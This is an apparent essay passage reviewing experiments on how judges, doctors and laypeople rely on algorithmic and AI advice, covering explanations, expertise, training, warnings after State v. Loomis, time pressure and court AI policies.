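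Participants also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average guess of people who hadn't seen it, it moved estimates about 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, the two figures were almost the same. Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Green and Chen link this second gap to facts such as prior arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

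Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that advice had a weaker effect. They asked 103 people whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they showed people a model's prediction, told them of its 68% accuracy, and let them answer again. People changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Because the question was yes-or-no, every change either corrected an error or introduced one, so the rise in accuracy implies about 230 corrections and 160 new errors.

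In follow-up experiments, the researchers revealed the true outcome after every case or paid people for correct answers. Neither made people more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were weak and their scores came without explanations, but they show that people can make poor use of a score without deferring to it completely.

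### How experiments measure reliance

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after showing them the model's advice, so they could separate the advice's influence from coincidental agreement. People agreed with the model 71.7% of the time before seeing its advice and 77.3% of the time after. Coincidental agreement also occurred in Dane County, where the judge's decisions often matched PSA recommendations that the judge had never seen.

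Asking for a first answer, giving advice and then asking again has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 used this sequence. The most informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice conflict. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two measures for them:

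relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

An overseer needs both to be high. Overall accuracy can rise while the second falls. In an invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the tool is right in 70, and people keep any first answer it agrees with.

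| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, right advice | 40 right | 40 right |
| Wrong first answer, right advice | 12 of 30 corrected | 18 of 30 corrected |
| Right first answer, wrong advice | 15 of 20 kept | 11 of 20 kept |
| Wrong first answer, wrong advice | 0 of 10 right | 0 of 10 right |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 69% |

The explanation raises accuracy by two points, but wrong advice now turns nine right answers into wrong ones, up from five. People have moved closer to following the tool every time, which would make them right 70% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise the gain in accuracy, but a court that wants a human to catch the tool's mistakes has a worse overseer than it would without the explanation.

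Asking participants for a first answer, as these studies do, has a drawback because it can itself change how they decide. In a second 2019 experiment, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score for bail and for loans (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Across the two settings, people did best when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the score. A judge who finds the score in the file before forming a view may therefore be worse at resisting wrong advice than the participants in these studies.

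### Experiments that add an explanation

In early tests, explanations mostly failed at their intended purpose, which is to help people reject bad advice by showing them the bad reasons behind it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, according to a summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Other early research, which Green and Chen cite, found that people made no better decisions with a simple model than with a black box. This weakens Rudin's case for readable models, although a defence lawyer may still need a readable model to contest a score.

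Green and Chen tested an explanation in a bail experiment using recidivism data, in which 1,156 participants each assessed 40 defendants. One group saw the risk score with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down. The researchers thought this might stop people from counting a criminal record twice. This group made better predictions than people who saw no score. But no group relied on the score more when it was more accurate, and racial bias persisted in all of them.

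Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to name the species in 12 photographs of birds, using reference pictures. The AI was right on seven of the 12, about as often as an average participant. Some people saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the parts of the photo that mattered most to that answer, calculated with SHAP, or the two training photos that the model treated as most similar, or both.

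| Explanation | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers kept despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Important features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples gave up right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. The 95% range is wide, from 1 to about 25 percentage points, and the researchers chose their comparisons after collecting the data. The result still makes sense, because when a model misidentifies a bird, the photos it selects as most similar may well look like that bird, which makes the mistake more convincing. Similar past cases could mislead a judge in the same way, since they would share the features that caused the tool's error.

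In a second task, participants guessed the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people with examples guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with highlighted features, yet the examples had not helped them reject the AI's wrong answers. Mayne and colleagues use predictability to test faithfulness, so an explanation could do well on their test and still make someone a worse overseer.

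Highlighting important features made no significant difference in the bird study. An earlier experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues discuss, found that highlighting helped people accept correct advice when classifying text. Raees and Papangelis list both feature and example explanations among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. The evidence is too mixed for a court to expect either format to help.

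**Written reasons and evidence.** Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a list of factors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

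In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026), 208 people considered eight claims and chose either to use an AI's verdict or to do more research. Two documents of evidence were one click away, on the same screen as the verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for how certain the AI was.

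The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict. People who saw reasons for the verdict accepted 76% of right verdicts and 39% of wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% for people who saw no reasons. But fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups compared with 83% of people who saw no reasons. Warren and colleagues suggest that the reasons often gave people enough to decide. Reading less saved effort here without detectable harm, but a judge who reads a summary instead of the officer's statement could miss a fact that the summary leaves out.

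Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions, more than any other source. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked on them only 10–28% of the time. Keeping the documents on the same screen probably increased their use, although participants also had little else to do during the task. Statistics made some participants trust documents more, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

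A November 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues shows most clearly that explanations can raise accuracy without helping people spot errors. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photos and technical details, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation, and some also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the details alone.

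| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw all three. The researchers call this a gain in appropriate reliance, which they measure by whether the final decision was correct. The gain came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. Across both comparisons, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. That fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations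 helped people detect errors.

Even that gain is uncertain, because it was significant on the planned one-sided test but would be borderline on a stricter two-sided one. Participants also did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the measured agreement includes some cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. Every group would have done better by always following the AI, and more than two thirds of all overrides were of correct advice.

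The separate verdicts had a clearer effect, lowering the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. People became more willing to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed, although by design it was no more accurate in those cases. A risk report in which several scores or methods agree could give a judge the same unjustified confidence, especially if they all rely on one faulty record.

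### Hundreds of experiments together

Single experiments differ in task, tool and participants, so pooling their results helps show whether people and AI usually do well together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% range −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the earlier calculation that a more accurate tool is harder to improve on.

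*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a larger analysis by the same researchers, covering only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The studies measured outcomes ranging from speed to creative quality, so the averages are a rough guide to any one job.

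In the new analysis, people using AI improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This may not reflect better oversight. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will produce such a gain, as happened with the used cars. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. They also warn that the finding of a larger gain is exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in ways that explain it.

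The 2024 analysis applies better to the PSA, because the 2026 one excludes simple predictive models. The 2026 figures are more relevant to a court considering a language model to summarise files or draft decisions. Neither analysis gives much reason to expect that a judge using a good tool will make better decisions than the tool alone, although a court may want a judge involved for other reasons.

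### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives the leading account of these mixed results. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. They can accept the advice, check it, or do the task themselves. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Many earlier experiments used explanations that did not do this. For example, checking a written reason for the answer to a reading question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

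A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal this, L the loss from acting on wrong advice and v the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Checking is worthwhile if

d × p × L > v.

An explanation can help by lowering v or raising d. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people who had to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change over-reliance. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, people with explanations accepted wrong advice less often. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with a hard maze.

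Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue that explanations help people outperform an AI only if people can use them to verify its answer. This fits the results with sources and evidence well. A link or a document gives the reader something to compare with the AI's claim, whereas a fluent reason may only restate the claim in more words. The argument also explains why showing similar birds helped little, since two more photos do not settle which species is in the first.

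The account has limits. People may misjudge how likely an error is, or trust an explanation because it sounds expert, and so skip a check that was worth making. Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

### What a judge can verify at a bail hearing

A bail judge cannot use an explanation to check whether the defendant will come back to court, because that is unknown when the judge decides. The judge can verify only what went into the score and how the tool added it up.

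A good explanation could save a lot of time on those checks. Comparing all nine PSA entries with court records could take most of a five-minute hearing. If the report showed the points for each entry, and that the shoplifter's recommendation depended on the second missed hearing, the judge could check that entry first and ask the clerk about it in half a minute. A list of "important factors" without points would be less useful, because the judge couldn't tell which correction would change the recommendation.

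The possible benefit is still limited by the share of errors that come from the inputs. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 recommendations turn out wrong, two because of a mistaken entry and 18 because the defendant behaved differently from most people with the same record. A judge who checked every entry perfectly would catch two of the 20. To catch any of the other 18, the judge would need information the algorithm does not have, such as a threat in the officer's statement, which an explanation of the score would not contain.

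In their experiments on recidivism data, Green and Chen gave participants the same recorded facts that the model had used, so there was no mismatch between the profile and the score to find. Many of the model's errors were reasonable forecasts that happened not to come true, so participants who failed to spot them were not necessarily careless. These experiments are good evidence that laypeople add little to a forecast, but almost no evidence on whether an explanation helps someone notice a mistake in the file, such as a hearing recorded twice. Researchers could test that by planting such mistakes in some of the files.

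The effort account also suggests that judges will check a recommendation less carefully when they are unlikely to be blamed for a mistake, such as detaining someone needlessly. If judges respond to incentives as the maze participants did, they will examine a recommendation to release more closely than one to detain, even when both are explained equally clearly. None of the experiments described here tested this.

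More complex AI could be easier or harder to check, depending on its task. If a random forest predicts new arrests, the judge cannot know the outcome, as with the PSA, and also has no points to add up. A language model that summarises a case file makes claims that a judge can compare with the file, and page references beside each claim would make this easier. But if the model also recommends detention, the references can support only the facts it cites, and the judge would still have to decide whether those facts justify detention.

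### Laypeople in place of judges

None of the experiments described here gave explanations to judges. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and about half listed this as a limitation.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend the choice not to use judges as participants. They argue that judges differ in their experience with such tools and come from courts with different attitudes to bail, which could distort a comparison. But researchers could randomly assign judges to see an explanation or not, and those differences would balance out with enough judges, though recruiting enough of them would be harder.

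Judges know the law, recognise odd entries in a criminal record and have to answer for their decisions, so they may read an explanation more critically than an online worker paid a few dollars. They also handle many more cases and have established habits. The laboratory results are a reason to test an explanation on judges before relying on it, but they do not establish how large its effect on judges would be.

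## Experiments on expertise, training and time

A judge may be harder to mislead than an online worker, because deciding cases is the judge's job. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this when they compared studies of AI systems that advise people. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it had recruited workers on the website Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Two others had tested experts on tasks unlike their real work. When experts did something close to their own job, three studies found weak evidence of automation bias and four found none. (The groups add up to one study too many, so the counts are approximate.)

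These studies differ in incentives and task as well as expertise. Online workers have a financial reason to finish quickly. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than describing what is already there. The survey gives reason to expect less automation bias from bail judges than from online workers, because judges are experts doing familiar work, but more than from other experts, because that work is prediction.

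### Experts and bad advice

Some experts follow wrong advice even in their daily work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

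A citation can also make doctors more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice was right, they corrected 77% of their wrong answers if a cited source seemed to support the advice, compared with 34% if no source did. When the advice was wrong, they kept only 35% of their right answers if a source seemed to support it, compared with 92% if no source did. The researchers did not attach the citations at random, so the supported answers may have been more convincing in other ways too.

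Military cadets resisted wrong advice better than other young people who had attended university. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets saw each aircraft for seven or ten seconds, then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

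Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference. Knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

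The cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They changed 8.5% of their answers when they learned that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. A judge who gave more weight to a score after seeing good local validation results would be responding in a similar way.

The cadets made no better use of correct advice. In about 45% of trials in both groups, the AI was right and people kept their own answer. Kahn and colleagues count all of these as rejections of the advice. Judging by the number of trials, some seem to be cases in which the AI had confirmed the person's first answer, so the true rejection rate is probably lower.

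### When distrust pays

Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort. GPT-4's advice was right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table compares people who received no advice with people who saw only the AI's verdict.

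| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with advice | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors in cases the AI got wrong, without advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors in cases the AI got wrong, with advice | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors in cases the AI got right, without advice | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors in cases the AI got right, with advice | 20.6% | 13.4% |

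Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 22 for the online participants. But the tutors also gained less from correct advice, which was four times as common as wrong advice. Across all versions of the task, the online participants were more accurate, averaging 74.7% compared with the tutors' 71.2%.

The tutors did no better than the online participants when neither group had advice, so they had little basis for trusting their own judgement more. Their average age was 22, and both groups had just completed the same short lesson on effective praise. The study therefore shows how people can behave when they have professional confidence but no greater skill at the task. Some bail judges may be in the same position, since experience did not predict which judges' overrides improved decisions in the mid-Atlantic city.

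In another experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey about AI, those with more negative views of it were more accurate because they missed fewer errors.

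These results are compatible because the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases in one experiment and a fifth in the other, and a more accurate tool is harder to improve on. A court needs to know how often its tool is wrong to tell whether its overseers should be more sceptical.

### Knowledge of the case, the tool and statistics

Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish knowledge of the field, of AI and of data analysis. In a bail court, these roughly correspond to knowledge of the case, the tool and statistics. Knowledge of the case helps a judge notice the shoplifter's duplicated hearing, knowledge of the tool lets the judge see that the duplicate changes the score, and knowledge of statistics helps the judge read the score correctly.

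Years on the bench mainly provide the first kind of knowledge, which may not include the technical rules behind an entry. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. A duplicated hearing resembles the easier errors, while a charge that the county wrongly counts as violent resembles the harder ones, because the entry looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the definition.

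The best-known evidence on judges' understanding of statistics dates from 2001, when Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 US state judges about the criteria courts use to screen scientific evidence. These include whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove it wrong, and how often a method produces errors. Most judges considered the criteria useful, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

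Explaining an error rate to an interviewer is harder than using one in a report, and today's judges may know more. But in the Pennsylvania interviews, 13 of 15 judges had a false belief about their own sentencing tool, so there is little reason to assume that judges now know more. Neither study tested whether judges with more technical knowledge are better at overriding recommendations.

### Training

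Training seems the obvious way to give overseers knowledge they lack. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

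Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. Since this difference is averaged over all cases, the loss in the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

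Doctors in the trial were still swayed by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The 14-point gap also overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the other group got right advice in every case, so part of the gap comes from the help that group received. Doctors working alone might have scored somewhere in between. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also can't show whether training helped, because all 60 of its doctors were trained and only their access to a language model varied.

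The evidence on the trained judges in the mid-Atlantic city has the same gap. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with practice on a chatbot. It notes that even in medicine, few researchers have evaluated automation bias in this kind of early training.

Practice might work better than lectures if people learn which of their decisions were wrong. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, and this made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. Their experiment tested only part of the idea, because nobody told participants which figures were wrong and many may not have noticed the early errors. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues revealed the outcome after each case in their experiment on reoffending, but people became no more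 responsive to the model's advice.

A course built on planted record errors would give judges much clearer feedback than one built on predictions, although it would prepare them only for that kind of error. Judges see what a real error looks like when they are told that an entry was a duplicate. They may learn very little from being told that a released defendant missed court, since the release may still have been a sound decision.

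### Warnings and the Loomis case

A written warning costs less than training, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court required one in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. The state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a COMPAS risk assessment attached to his file rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge called him "at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history on supervision and the risk assessment.

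Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were secret. At a later hearing, an expert witness testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The sentencing judge replied that the sentence would have been the same without the score. As in Dane County's bail hearings, nobody could check whether the score had changed the decision in an individual case.

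The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The court required any report containing a score to carry written cautions. Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, lists the tool's proprietary nature and the state of its validation among them. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (ProPublica, 2016) adds that the ruling cited ProPublica's own investigation of COMPAS.

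Loomis's file already contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the score as a factor in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited it when refusing probation. A judge can therefore have a clear warning in the file and still use a score contrary to it, though one case can't show that warnings fail in general.

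*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's solution of warning people about the limits of algorithmic advice. The researchers gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Wording the warnings more plainly made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

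A warning can change a participant's estimate without changing the decision. Suppose a participant refuses bail to anyone they think has more than a 50% chance of reoffending. If a warning lowers their estimate for one defendant from 70% to 60%, they still refuse bail. The warnings also don't include what a judge most needs to correct a score, which is whether it is too high or too low. A judge who learns that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin has a reason to doubt a high score, but no basis for adjusting it up or down.

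Stronger measures did change decisions, but made them worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined prominent graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less often and were especially likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth. This is the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier worry about.

### Time pressure

Bail hearings often last only a few minutes, so time pressure matters at least as much as what judges know. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was accurate on about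 half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI's advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But doctors also need to know whether a sample is above or below 25% tumour cells, because some DNA tests are unreliable below that level. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Experts followed it from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 answers (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct side in 29.

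The countdown did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition, but they were further from the truth when time was short. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

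reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|),

where "first" is the expert's estimate without the AI. An expert who first said 20%, saw advice of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, and chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A countdown poorly imitates the time pressure in a busy court, which comes from the number of files still waiting. AI doesn't necessarily relieve that pressure. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring study, adding a written reason to the AI's verdict raised the tutors' average time per case from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds without significantly improving accuracy. A court that expects a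 tool to free up time for checking should first measure whether it does.

### The effort of disagreeing

Agreeing with a tool is often less work than disagreeing. In Kentucky, a judge who departed from the tool's recommendation had to give a reason. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of extra work by making half of their participants enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The participants who had to enter corrections flagged fewer of the wrong figures.

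They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. It was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work apparently discouraged both justified and unjustified corrections. Requiring judges to give reasons for an override might therefore prevent some bad overrides without reducing overall accuracy, but it might also let through some errors that judges are there to catch.

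The requirement in this experiment was also more useful than those on many court forms, because finding the right figure can reveal whether the AI's figure was wrong. Writing "flight risk" on a form makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing, but doesn't make the judge check anything. A court could even out the work by asking for a short reason in both cases, but Beck and colleagues did not test that.

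Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, since higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments. Or many participants may already have been trying hard but lacked the knowledge to find the remaining errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

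Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The simplest version hides the advice until the person has recorded a decision. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche reach a similar conclusion from several studies, and add that people who form their own view first may make more accurate decisions. This agrees with Green and Chen's result for bail and loans.

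The drawback of cognitive forcing, here having people decide before they see advice, is that it takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared it with showing advice at the start. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start were significantly faster, and in some conditions just as accurate. Over-reliance among people who decided first also rose slightly under time pressure, so cognitive forcing may protect against it less when people are in a hurry.

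Whether the AI gives its opinion first or second may matter less for some experts. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI in either order, though they did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

If recording a first decision took a judge one minute, a list of 30 cases would take half an hour longer. A rushed judge could also enter the same first decision every time just to see the score. Courts could detect this only if they kept the first decisions as well as the final ones.

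### From clinics to courtrooms

Very little of this evidence comes from courts. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed judges, and *Loomis* shows how one judge used a score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača used real criminal cases, but their participants were laypeople whose decisions did not affect anyone's freedom. The experiments on training, time pressure and effort come from medicine and office work, and those comparing experts with laypeople come from tutoring and the military.

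In most of these experiments, participants could find the right answer in front of them, in a tissue sample, an aircraft's tail or a table. A judge who compares a PSA entry with court records does similar work, so the results on effort and time pressure probably apply best to that task. They apply less well to how judges treat the forecast itself, which nobody can check at the hearing.

Researchers also tend to make advice wrong unusually often, because they need enough errors to study. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a working AI system with pathologists, and the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, or a tenth, pathologists adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy. They did much better than the radiologists, perhaps because real errors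 are easier to notice than planted ones. But a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so an overseer who almost never meets an error may stop looking for them.

Working conditions can also change the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without one. The doctors apparently did not copy the assessments, but similar notes can't show whether they would have caught a mistake. Judges face their own pressures, such as elections and the fear of blame.

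Unlike most court research, many of the medical experiments used language models or image-recognition systems. This makes them closer than studies of the PSA to the situation of a judge who receives an AI-written case summary. Their participants included highly trained people working in their own field, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

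## Proposals for training, certifying and staffing overseers

Courts increasingly expect judges to check AI output themselves, but there is little evidence that training prepares them to do so. The *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales on 9 October 2026, allows AI to support judges' decisions but not replace them.

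### What courts ask of judges now

Scottish Legal News' *England* describes safeguards on judges' use of AI. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A judge who uses AI-generated material must review, verify and approve it, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses the legal, ethical and security issues of each new tool before it comes into use.

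The Judicial College offers training in person, online and through recordings. Scottish Legal News does not mention any test of whether judges can find mistakes after the training. The policy accompanies the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which sets out the main risks and suggests ways to reduce them. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) summarises the guidance as requiring judges to understand AI's limits before they use it. The lead judge encouraged colleagues to read the guidance, which is much weaker than requiring them to show that they understood it.

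The pilots in England and Wales used AI for tasks such as summarising documents, transcribing and building chronologies, so these judges are not checking risk scores. The pilots also examined how much human checking the output needed, which a court must know to judge whether a tool saves any time.

Other countries have made less progress. Ontario's courts were still developing policies and issuing guidelines in June 2026, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Lack of uniformity’: Courts, tribunals have an AI consistency problem* that an Australian Federal Court judge complained of a "lack of uniformity" in what judges and tribunal members understand about AI, including its risks and when to use it.

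The US federal courts have concentrated on evidence that a party brings to trial. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires judges to screen expert testimony for reliability. That rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. In August 2025 an advisory committee published a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to such output.

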